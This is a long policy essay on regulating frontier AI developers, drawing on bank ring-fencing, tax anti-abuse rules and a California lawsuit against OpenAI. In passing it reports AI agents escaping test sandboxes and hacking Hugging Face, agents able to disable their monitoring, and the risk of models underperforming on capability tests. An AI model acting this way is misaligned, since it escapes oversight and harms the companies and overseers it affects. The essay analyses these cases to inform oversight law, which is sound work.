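A company would also have a strong reason to hide the next escape. If outsiders discover only one hidden escape in five, the penalty for hiding one must be more than five times the penalty for reporting it to deter this, or more than $500 million in this example. A higher penalty for hiding works only if the company knows about the escape, and OpenAI says it did not know about its escape in July until Hugging Face told it. If the charge depends on a company's own monitoring, the company can profit from monitoring poorly unless the law also penalises it for failing to notice escapes.

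Near misses are also only a proxy for catastrophe, so a company could eliminate sandbox escapes and remain careless about biological weapons. Still, of the three approaches, targeting near misses suits AI best at present, because they have already happened often enough to count and someone can be made to pay for them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now trying something similar with laws that do not mention AI. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights shared by a community or many people.

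To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's safety statements were likely to mislead people. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, broke its internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. The claim will depend largely on what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made each promise.

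The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and the attack did limited damage. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI could argue that the attack injured only one company. The state's case rests on the continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet, and the complaint lists similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases that held health information.

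In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was no worse than normal. But it also helps the state, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI should have planned for a problem that every lab knew about.

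SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the break-in, but these laws could, because they don't depend on a list of serious incidents. A business can breach the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people even if nobody is hurt. Nuisance law lets a court order a company to end a continuing danger. Boone reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's discovery that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would not cover such a failure if it stayed inside the company.

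The state seeks only $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements to customers as separate violations. But court orders matter more than the fines, because a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits from the practices.

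General law is also slow, and its enforcers often lack information. The attack happened in July, the investigation became public in September, and the state sued in November. The trial has not yet taken place. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A good reporting law would have given the state much of the evidence it wanted earlier, so the two kinds of law work better together. An AI statute should therefore state that complying with it is no defence under general law. A sentence like that in the British rulebook might have prevented the court case over payment protection insurance.

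### Can a ban wait for its outcome?

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a law could never work in time, because it would apply only after the harm, when nobody was left to enforce it. The lawyer wants legislators to ban specific precursors, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or deceive systematically, and to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. The proposal is modeled on nuclear controls, which apply at thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, before anyone has built a bomb.

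The argument is right about a law triggered by extinction, but less convincing about a law triggered by something that *could* cause it. The second law applies as soon as the risk exists, just as drunk driving is illegal before the driver hits anyone. But the risk is hard to prove. The company will say its model could not cause extinction, and a court will have no accepted way to decide. One of the lawyer's examples also relies on a broad standard rather than a crisp threshold. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security without any deliberate breach, but someone has to interpret what "adequate" means.

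A reader's reply compares the proposal to the former American ban on assault weapons. The ban listed models and features, some largely cosmetic, and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. A precise list can therefore fail to serve its purpose from the start. The same reader suggests that governments publish a list of forbidden steps and also forbid any new route to superintelligence that the list missed. The lawyer answers that companies will tell their counsel to find a way around whatever text a government signs. Another reader suggests starting with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves.

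That last suggestion seems the most practical, though it would stop some harmless work. Plutonium is easy to define and is physically connected to a bomb. AI has no equally good proxy, and compute, the nearest one, has become a worse guide to capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) warns that new capabilities or development methods could make even its draft treaty less effective.

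### The superintelligence bill

A bill now before Congress is meant to ban both the outcome and its precursors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level also counts.

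The bill would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says the bill lists six of these traits, any one of which is enough. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. The ban would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even internally.

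This wording closes most of the loopholes listed for the hypothetical rule. A developer can't escape the obligation by distilling a smaller model that can still hack, keeping the model inside the company, or passing it to a partner. But someone still has to measure the traits, so a developer could try to make the model underperform on the test.

Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is hard to accept as a general objection, since a law meant to prevent catastrophe has to apply before the harm occurs. The article's objection to the bill's breadth is stronger. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. The sponsors may want that, as they also propose to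 pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules. But an inspector cannot use a trait that every leading model shares to identify the most dangerous ones, and a permanent ban on all of them is a different policy from a ban on superintelligence.

The penalties could include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for the firm. Prison can deter executives even when the firm is worth less than the harm it might cause. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness seems a reasonable standard when the danger is this large, but only if developers can tell beforehand which systems are illegal, and the phrase "could lead to" is too vague for that.

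A drafter could keep the traits and specify how much of each a model must have to be covered. For research, the law might cover a model that completes most of a secret set of research tasks without human help, in a test run by an independent body. Each task would be one that takes a specialist a week. The thresholds would need regular revision, and a company could still hide what its model can do, but developers would know roughly whether the law applied to them. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once and never defines it, so the shorter bill would first have to define it.

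## How to write an obligation on the structure

A law could slow recursive self-improvement without defining it. It could impose a structural obligation by specifying who inside a company may let a new model work on AI research, and who outside the company can refuse permission. The cap on bankers' bonuses imposed no such obligation, so HSBC's pay committee could still set total pay and choose how to divide it.

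The table gives sample wording for six parts of an AI company's structure. The $1 billion is a placeholder, and "the agency" is whichever public body enforces the law.

| Part of the structure | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| The whole company | This law applies to any developer that, together with every business it controls or shares models with, spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. |
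| Every stage of a model's life | The duties begin when training begins, and they cover use by the developer's own staff and its own AI agents. |
| Who writes the standard | The agency sets minimum safeguards. A developer may add to them but may not replace them. |
| Who classifies a model | The agency decides a model's risk tier. Until it does, the developer must apply the safeguards for the highest tier it cannot rule out. |
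| Who can stop a release | A developer may not train, use or release a model without written approval from its chief risk officer. Only the board may dismiss that officer, and it must tell the agency why. |
| How those people are paid | Nobody who approves a model may gain from its release through pay of any kind, under whatever name. |

The wording on releases requires an approval, so if the chief risk officer does nothing, the model isn't released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework with the opposite default. A government body would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team needs six weeks for each evaluation. Two teams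 could finish about 17 of the 30. The developers would release the other 13 unexamined and still comply with the framework.

A ban on release bonuses would miss the larger incentive, because senior staff often hold shares. A chief risk officer with $10 million in shares gains $500,000 if a launch lifts the price by 5%. In practice, the sample wording would mean paying a few people in cash, or in a fund that holds the whole market. This would also remove a reason for caution, since someone who must hold shares for years loses money if a disaster ruins the company. A drafter could restore some of that financial risk by requiring the company to recover past pay from anyone who approved a model in breach of the law.

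Having a public body write the standard doesn't guarantee that it will be strict. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Commerce Department official set the minimum content of every company's framework and review it each year. But the bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a company expected $200 billion a year in benefits, a 10% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion a year.

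The same official would write criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new disclosure. Such criteria would have helped in the dispute over Google's Deep Think, although the developer would still apply them itself. The official could also raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though the compute threshold will need to be lowered as algorithms improve.

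### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for laws that target companies. Their sample trigger covers any business that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic spends several times that in a quarter, so a law with this trigger would cover it.

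Many of the dangers they describe come from how a company operates or how its models combine, rather than from any single model. A company may guard an algorithmic secret badly and lose it to a foreign government. It may hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch saboteurs. It may own one model that acts skilfully and autonomously but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could pass a test alone, while the two together pose a serious risk.

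Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Medicines rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve each one separately. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

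A company-wide duty also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers would disclose at regular intervals which dangerous abilities they had found in anything they were training, storing or running. Between disclosures, they would report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whatever they called it.

A spending trigger also gives developers less reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because it applies whatever the results. If a law applies only once a developer finds such an ability, the developer has a reason not to look. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic under its old policy. Even with a spending trigger, the pressure returns if stricter duties still depend on test results.

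The obvious way to avoid such an obligation is to split the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that a sham would stand out because so few companies work at the frontier. They are probably right about crude schemes. But Britain also had a test of control in the 1980s, and company lawyers designed orphan subsidiaries to get around it. A developer could spend $0.9 billion itself and own half of a joint venture that spends another $0.9 billion. If neither owner controls the venture, a common-control test would treat them as two businesses, each spending less than $1 billion. For this reason, the sample wording also includes businesses that share models.

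Even careful drafters can define a company's affiliates too narrowly. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer "together with its affiliates", but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes subsidiaries the developer owns directly. A judge would probably correct the mistake, but drafters shouldn't rely on that, because British officials insisted on the wording in the Argyll case.

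Small developers with dangerous models are a harder problem. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost about $37 million in three years, far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime for smaller firms if there are few of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models might eventually be necessary, but worry about the effect on personal liberty.

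A drafter can narrow the gap by joining the tests with "or", so that the law covers any company that spends a lot or whose model shows a listed dangerous ability. Recent proposals use "and". Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developers also exceed $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The FRONTIER Act likewise applies only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations and high revenue and spending. A company escapes such a law by failing any test joined by "and", so a developer that never trained a model above the compute threshold would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act however much it spent.

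The opposite complaint is that regulating a whole company burdens work unrelated to the danger. A firm that builds frontier models may also make spam filters and weather forecasts. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on general-purpose AI, and they expect the duties to concentrate on risky activities. But if the company decides which activities are risky, it can leave out any it doesn't want examined. A short register of all its AI projects would take little work to keep, and would let the agency, rather than the company, choose which ones to examine.

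This is all legal reasoning and analogy, and the paper calls its suggestions exploratory. Evidence about how structural duties work has to come from older industries.

### The ring-fence around British banks

After the financial crisis, Britain wanted to protect people's bank accounts without having to rescue the trading businesses attached to them. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 required the largest banking groups to move deposits from households and small businesses into a separate legal entity by 2019. That "ring-fenced" bank has its own board and capital, deals with the rest of the group much as it would with an outsider, and may not do most kinds of trading. The duty concerns which entity holds the deposits and who controls it, so a bank gains nothing by renaming a product.

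Parliament expected the banks to look for ways around the ring-fence. On the advice of its Commission on Banking Standards, it "electrified" the ring-fence by giving regulators the power, with the Treasury's consent, to break up a group that undermined the rules. This made *F* very large in the earlier inequality, because a bank that tried a clever workaround could have its whole group broken up.

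The fence did change how banks behaved. In the Bank of England working paper *Separating Retail and Investment Banking*, Chavaz and Elliott (2020) found that once groups could no longer use retail deposits to fund investment banking, they shifted towards mortgages and away from credit lines and underwriting for companies. Households got cheaper loans, but the mortgage market became more concentrated and smaller banks took more risk.

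The ring-fencing rules also influenced banks that were not subject to them. The rules applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits, and in June 2020 Goldman Sachs stopped accepting new customers at Marcus, its British savings bank, as it approached that figure. This was bunching below a threshold, but it also partly served the rules' purpose by limiting how much of the public's savings an investment bank held outside the ring-fence.

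The government made the larger exceptions to ring-fencing. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought it for £1, and the Treasury exempted the new subsidiary from the ring-fencing rules. A review for the Treasury, chaired by Keith Skeoch, had concluded in 2022 that newer powers to wind up failing banks were gradually overtaking the benefits of ring-fencing. It recommended exempting groups that did little investment banking. In February 2025 the government did so and raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion. Later that year the heads of four large banks asked it to abolish ring-fencing.

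That request suggests the rule is hard to avoid, because firms have little reason to campaign against a rule they can easily get around. It also suggests that structural duties are vulnerable to lobbying, since firms that can't easily drift into literal compliance press for the law to be weakened instead. We also don't know whether the ring-fence would hold in a crisis, because no large British bank has failed since it was introduced.

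An AI ring-fence could put a company's model weights, and the decision to run them, in an entity whose directors have no stake in sales. The company would then need that entity's agreement even for a release it had renamed a "limited preview".

### Plans that firms write for themselves

Ring-fencing imposes one structure on every bank, whereas management-based regulation makes each firm design its own. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. They argue that the right stage depends on whether firms are alike and whether the regulator can measure results.

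| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike | Prescribe a method or a result | Prescribe a method |
| Firms differ | Prescribe a result | Require each firm to plan |

Food safety is one of their examples. Factories make very different products, and an inspector cannot see most contamination, so regulators require each factory to identify where its food could become unsafe and control those points. Frontier AI seems to belong in the same category, because methods change quickly and nobody can directly observe the chance of a catastrophe.

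According to the theory, however, a firm may plan well and then not act on the plan if acting would cost it more than it would gain. The regulator must therefore examine both the plan and what the firm does with it, and do so more closely the further the firm's interests are from the public's.

Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, tested whether such duties reduce toxic pollution. Fourteen American states had required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Massachusetts, for example, required a certified planner to approve the plan but did not require the factory to carry it out. Bennear compared changes in pollution at about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed pollution everywhere, such as a recession.

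Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than comparable plants elsewhere, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. That is a large effect for laws that often required only a plan, and it is the best evidence that management-based regulation can produce real improvements. But the extra improvement lasted only about six years. The plants may have already made the cheap improvements, or planning may have become a routine that no longer turned up new ones. Either way, a legislature that evaluated the law after three years would have overestimated its long-term effect.

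There are two reasons to expect less from AI frameworks. First, a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so a good plan often paid for itself, whereas a better AI safeguard may delay a profitable product. Second, the factories had to report to a public register every year how many pounds of chemicals they released. Plants measured their own pollution and did not have to report chemicals they used in small amounts, but the figures still let outsiders compare the plan with a result. AI companies publish nothing that allows as clear a comparison for the dangers they are supposed to manage.

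### Cosmetic compliance

If an obligation doesn't include a measured result, a firm can build the required structure without changing its conduct. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examined American laws, in fields including pollution, securities and workplace discrimination, that reduce a firm's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct and growing evidence that they don't, and argued that many may be window-dressing.

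Codes of conduct and training courses are easy to copy, and a court can rarely tell after a scandal whether a programme worked. The federal sentencing guidelines stated that a programme's failure to prevent the offence did not by itself show that it was ineffective. That is fair to an honest firm, since no programme catches everything, but it also removes the clearest evidence against a dishonest one.

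Reducing penalties for firms that have compliance programmes can make an empty programme worth buying. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty, and a compliance programme costing $1 million would reduce that penalty to $4 million. The programme saves $3 million in expected penalties even if it prevents no violations. McBarnet's "fraud insurance" similarly reduced the loss after a failed scheme.

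Krawiec also noted that lawyers, consultants and compliance staff have an interest in more paperwork. They help to decide what a vague legal duty requires in practice, and they earn more when it requires a larger programme. Honest firms then pay for measures they don't need, because having fewer than the industry norm looks bad in court.

Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law, and limits the conclusion to regimes where liability depends on a compliance programme. That conclusion is compatible with Bennear's result, because having a plan did not reduce the factories' liability and the public could see whether their pollution fell.

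Structural duties can turn into paperwork. The chief risk officer in the sample wording, for example, could end up only signing forms. To make this less likely, the law should not reduce a company's liability merely because it has appointed the officer. It should also require the company to report something the officer is supposed to change, such as the number of times a model escaped its test environment.

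### Three proposals from 2026

On 18 November, California published recommendations for strengthening SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state, "not companies themselves", should set the baseline. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

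Twelve days later, Amodei outlined a federal law. The table compares both plans with the FRONTIER Act.

| Part of the structure | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Big spenders that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | All AI companies, for the baseline | Frontier AI companies |
| Stages covered | Includes decisions on internal use | Training, development and deployment | A risk assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins |
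| Who checks | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers | Independent testers | Agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | The state, in an emergency | The government, for an unacceptable risk |
| AI that builds its successors | Emergency orders can restrict internal use | A power to cap it | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

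All three reach inside the company, whereas most of SB 53's duties do so only through documents. They differ most in the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew it (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Amodei's version could block training as well as release, even if the unacceptable risk is not imminent. Lifland supports that power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

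The checkers' independence also varies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that under the FRONTIER Act each of the largest developers would choose its own licensed verifier. The verifier would see the company's full operations and, every six months, send its findings to the company and the government at the same time. The company could not soften the report before the government saw it, but it could still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency. To discourage leniency, the bill would put a verifier's licence at risk if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

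California's recommendations cover the most companies, possibly too many. A baseline for "all AI companies" would include a five-person firm that sells a scheduling assistant. A spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would let the state reserve the expensive duties for large developers.

Eight days before the recommendations appeared, Ziosi and colleagues named recursive self-improvement as a challenge California still needed to address. The state now describes it as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a company could have an engineer approve each design and claim that a human was involved. The foreign staff in the EU hiring example, who accepted nearly every recommendation, would serve the same purpose. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power a company may devote to AI research, which would not depend on that phrase. The company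 could still try to record research as customer service, so the agency would need to see how the company uses its data centres.

Amodei's wait also doesn't require a definition of self-improvement. During the wait, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. But the word "significantly" leaves a gap. If a company makes ten improvements of 5% each and none counts as significant, it never has to wait, even though its final model is 63% better (1.05^10 = 1.63) by whatever measure the law uses. A drafter could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small gains add up. The law should also cover unfinished versions, which could otherwise help with research before the wait begins.

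Lifland's group modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied even to small improvements. In the model, this wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The group stresses that these figures are very uncertain. A law that exempted small improvements would presumably cause shorter delays.

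Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and rivals. Lifland's group estimates that 14 days, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining adds only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

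Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are following, including several senior capability leads. This restructuring may matter more than the 14 days because it changes who has influence inside the company, but Anthropic can reverse it whenever it likes.

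Neither California's announcement nor Amodei's five principles address the pay of the people who approve a model. This omission is surprising after three decades of bankers' bonuses and share options, and it leaves the incentive to release models in place.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by raising costs for smaller rivals. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Amodei had expected the accusation. He noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's earlier calls for regulation had already drawn it.

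The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells the product it wants the government to regulate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf's newsletter on the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank examiners, because examiners have serious government penalties behind them. The November outline partly meets that objection by proposing compulsory access and government power to block models, but Congress has enacted neither.

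*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which Amodei says that a federal law should be mainly a minimum, that states should be free to go further "in most areas", and that complying should not protect a company from liability. A company seeking regulatory capture would usually want nearly the opposite, a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects anyone who complies from being sued. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei's position. The wording "in most areas" is a risk, though, because lobbyists could get a good deal counted among the exceptions.

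The waiting period is harder to judge, and who benefits would depend on its wording. If only a model more capable than any other in the industry has to wait, the leader waits while its rivals catch up, which would hurt Anthropic whenever it is ahead. If every company must wait after improving on its own previous model, they all slow down and Anthropic keeps any lead it has. The second version is safer for the public, because a model can be dangerous without being the most capable in the industry. That version also favors the leader, but a rule can benefit a company and still be a good rule, so an accusation of regulatory capture is not enough reason to reject it.

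*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. That is too sweeping, since Mowshowitz and Lifland were supportive, though both want stronger measures than Amodei does. Legislators who fear regulatory capture could likewise keep the duties but set the thresholds without the companies' help and let a public agency choose the evaluators.

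## How to stop avoidance, verify and enforce

Companies will find arrangements that the drafters did not foresee, no matter who sets the thresholds and picks the evaluators. Tax authorities face the same problem, and since 2013 Britain has had a rule against arrangements that comply with every specific tax law but still defeat what Parliament intended.

### Britain's general anti-abuse rule

The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the rule as a way to counteract schemes that are within the letter of the law but not what Parliament meant. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, uses it in five steps:

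1. HMRC shows that saving tax was one of the main purposes of an arrangement.
2. It shows that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".
3. It refers the case to an advisory panel of independent tax specialists. Until the panel stage is over, HMRC can issue only a provisional notice, under the terms of reference in HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* (2018).
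4. HMRC decides whether to go ahead. The panel's opinion does not bind it, but a court must take the opinion into account.
5. HMRC makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment to the tax bill.

The wording in step 2 is called the double reasonableness test. Hatjantonas (2012) traces it to a 2011 report by the barrister Graham Aaronson, who wanted to protect any arrangement that someone could reasonably regard as a reasonable choice. The test asks whether anyone could sensibly think the arrangement reasonable, whereas a single test would ask whether it was reasonable. Suppose seven out of ten fair-minded experts consider a scheme unreasonable, and the other three have good grounds for disagreeing. The scheme might well fail a single test but would pass the double one. A court would not count experts this way, but the rule heavily favours the taxpayer.

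HMRC lists signs of abuse, such as a tax loss much greater than the economic loss. Suppose a company loses £1 million on an investment, and a chain of contracts turns this into a £50 million tax loss. At a 25% tax rate, the company saves £12.5 million. A just adjustment would presumably allow only the real £1 million loss, which would save £250,000. Taxpayers are supposed to make this adjustment in their own returns, even if HMRC has sent no notice and the panel has given no opinion.

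The panel published its first opinion in 2017, four years after the rule took effect. It found that a company's use of a series of gold bullion transactions to reward staff was not a reasonable course of action. *Dirty dozen*, an update from ICAS, the Scottish accountants' professional body, says most practitioners hope never to encounter abusive arrangements. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, suggests that a broader range of opinions would help taxpayers see when the rule applies.

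Tax Research UK (2013), a campaigning blog, had predicted that the panel would be too tolerant, because its members came from the tax profession and the tax departments of big companies. The gold bullion opinion counts against that prediction, but only slightly, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has good reason to start with the worst.

Lawyers had the opposite worry, that nobody could know in advance what the rule covered. Phillips and Stewart (2013) warned that the answer was "not clear cut" for anyone whose affairs did not match the examples in HMRC's guidance. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, called the drafting obscure. This objection is serious because people should be able to find out what tax they owe before they sign a contract.

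*Bill Dodwell comments on the GAAR guidance* describes the features that narrow the rule. HMRC has the burden of proof, the double test protects any defensible choice, and the panel gives its views in the guidance and on particular transactions. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore falls on people who design schemes close to the rule's limits. That seems fair, but the drawback is that an aggressive scheme survives if it has a few respectable defenders.

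The same protection would allow more avoidance under an AI law, because experts disagree about so much of AI safety that some reasonable person will defend almost any arrangement. An AI version should therefore use a single test. HMRC also treats an arrangement as less suspect if it matches a practice that HMRC has accepted. An AI regulator should do this only for practices it has expressly approved, because a handful of AI companies could establish a practice within months by all doing the same thing, and McBarnet found that firms treat a regulator's silence as approval.

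### The banks that promised to follow the spirit of the law

Britain also has a close precedent for voluntary AI commitments. In 2009, HMRC introduced a Code of Practice on Taxation for Banks, which asks banks to comply with the spirit of tax law as well as the letter. HMRC's *The Code commitments* defines the "spirit" as the intentions of Parliament. Under the Code, a bank should plan its taxes only to support genuine commercial activity. Banks must also keep adequate controls over the transactions they enter into and be open with HMRC.

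Taxation's *Banks agree to code of tax practice* (2010) reports that only four banks had voluntarily signed the code by 17 October 2010, when the Treasury told HMRC to sign up all the major banks by the end of November. Eleven more then signed, so the signatories included the 15 largest banks.

By early 2013, most banks had adopted the code, but HMRC recognised weaknesses in it. The public could not see how the code was working, a bank lost nothing by refusing to sign, and a bank that broke the code faced no fixed consequences. Parliament responded in 2014 by requiring a yearly report of which banks have and have not signed. HMRC may also name a bank that has broken the code.

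Naming a bank takes a long time. Tax officials who have concerns must first raise them with HMRC's directors and the bank's board, and a dispute can go through four levels of escalation. Out-Law News explains that HMRC must also commission a report from an independent reviewer before deciding whether to name a bank.

The results look almost too good. According to HMRC's *The Code of Practice on Taxation for Banks* (2025), 314 banks had signed by March 2025 and only six had not. In the preceding year, HMRC found no breaches and escalated no new concerns. The code encourages banks to ask about any transaction whose tax result Parliament might not have intended, but none did. HMRC attributes this partly to a better understanding of the code and changing attitudes to tax avoidance.

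That may be right, but a bank that expects to hear "no" also has a reason not to ask. The year to March 2017 gives more cause for doubt, because HMRC also found no breaches then, although it said a few banks continued to "push the boundaries of acceptable tax planning" (Tax Journal, 2017). The procedure therefore sets a very high bar for finding a breach.

The code probably still had some effect. Tax Journal (2019) reports that HMRC's interventions in the following year prevented tax losses of around £170 million, and that most concerns never needed escalation. It is hard to say how much the code contributed, because the anti-abuse rule and public anger after the financial crisis were also discouraging banks from avoiding tax.

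Tax Research UK's *The Tax Code of Conduct for Banks* criticised the code for lacking legal backing and for leaving out the banks' advisers and auditors. It also argued that the government should make Parliament's intention easier to work out. A one-sentence statement of purpose can solve that last problem for an AI commitment.

### A clause for AI companies

This draft combines the code's promise with the anti-abuse rule's test. The "panel" is an independent body that a government appoints.

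> 1. These commitments exist to ensure that any AI system that could help cause a catastrophe is run only with controls that would prevent it. The company will follow that purpose as well as the wording.
> 2. If one of the main purposes of an arrangement is to avoid a commitment, and the arrangement leaves the danger in place, the commitment applies as if the company had not made the arrangement.
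> 3. To judge the purpose of an arrangement, the panel will consider what it changes apart from the company's duties, and how the company describes it to customers and investors. It is no defence that other companies do the same, unless the panel has approved the practice.
> 4. If the company is unsure whether a commitment applies, it will ask the panel and wait for an answer before going ahead.
> 5. The panel will publish its decisions and the names of companies that refuse to accept this clause.

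The fourth paragraph is stricter than anything in the tax rules because HMRC can collect unpaid tax years later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But the requirement to wait means a slow panel could block harmless releases, so the panel would need enough staff to answer within weeks.

The clause would cover the hypothetical "limited preview" of an unfiltered model, because the label changed only the company's duties. It would not cover a company that distils a small model mainly to make it cheaper to run. The compute threshold no longer covers that company, and the remedy is to change the threshold.

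Choosing the panel would be harder than it was for tax, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, own shares in those companies or have close friends there. A government could bar shareholders and give most of the seats to people from outside the industry, such as aviation or nuclear safety engineers, with AI specialists to advise them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

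A panel can judge only the information it has access to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its stated reason is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

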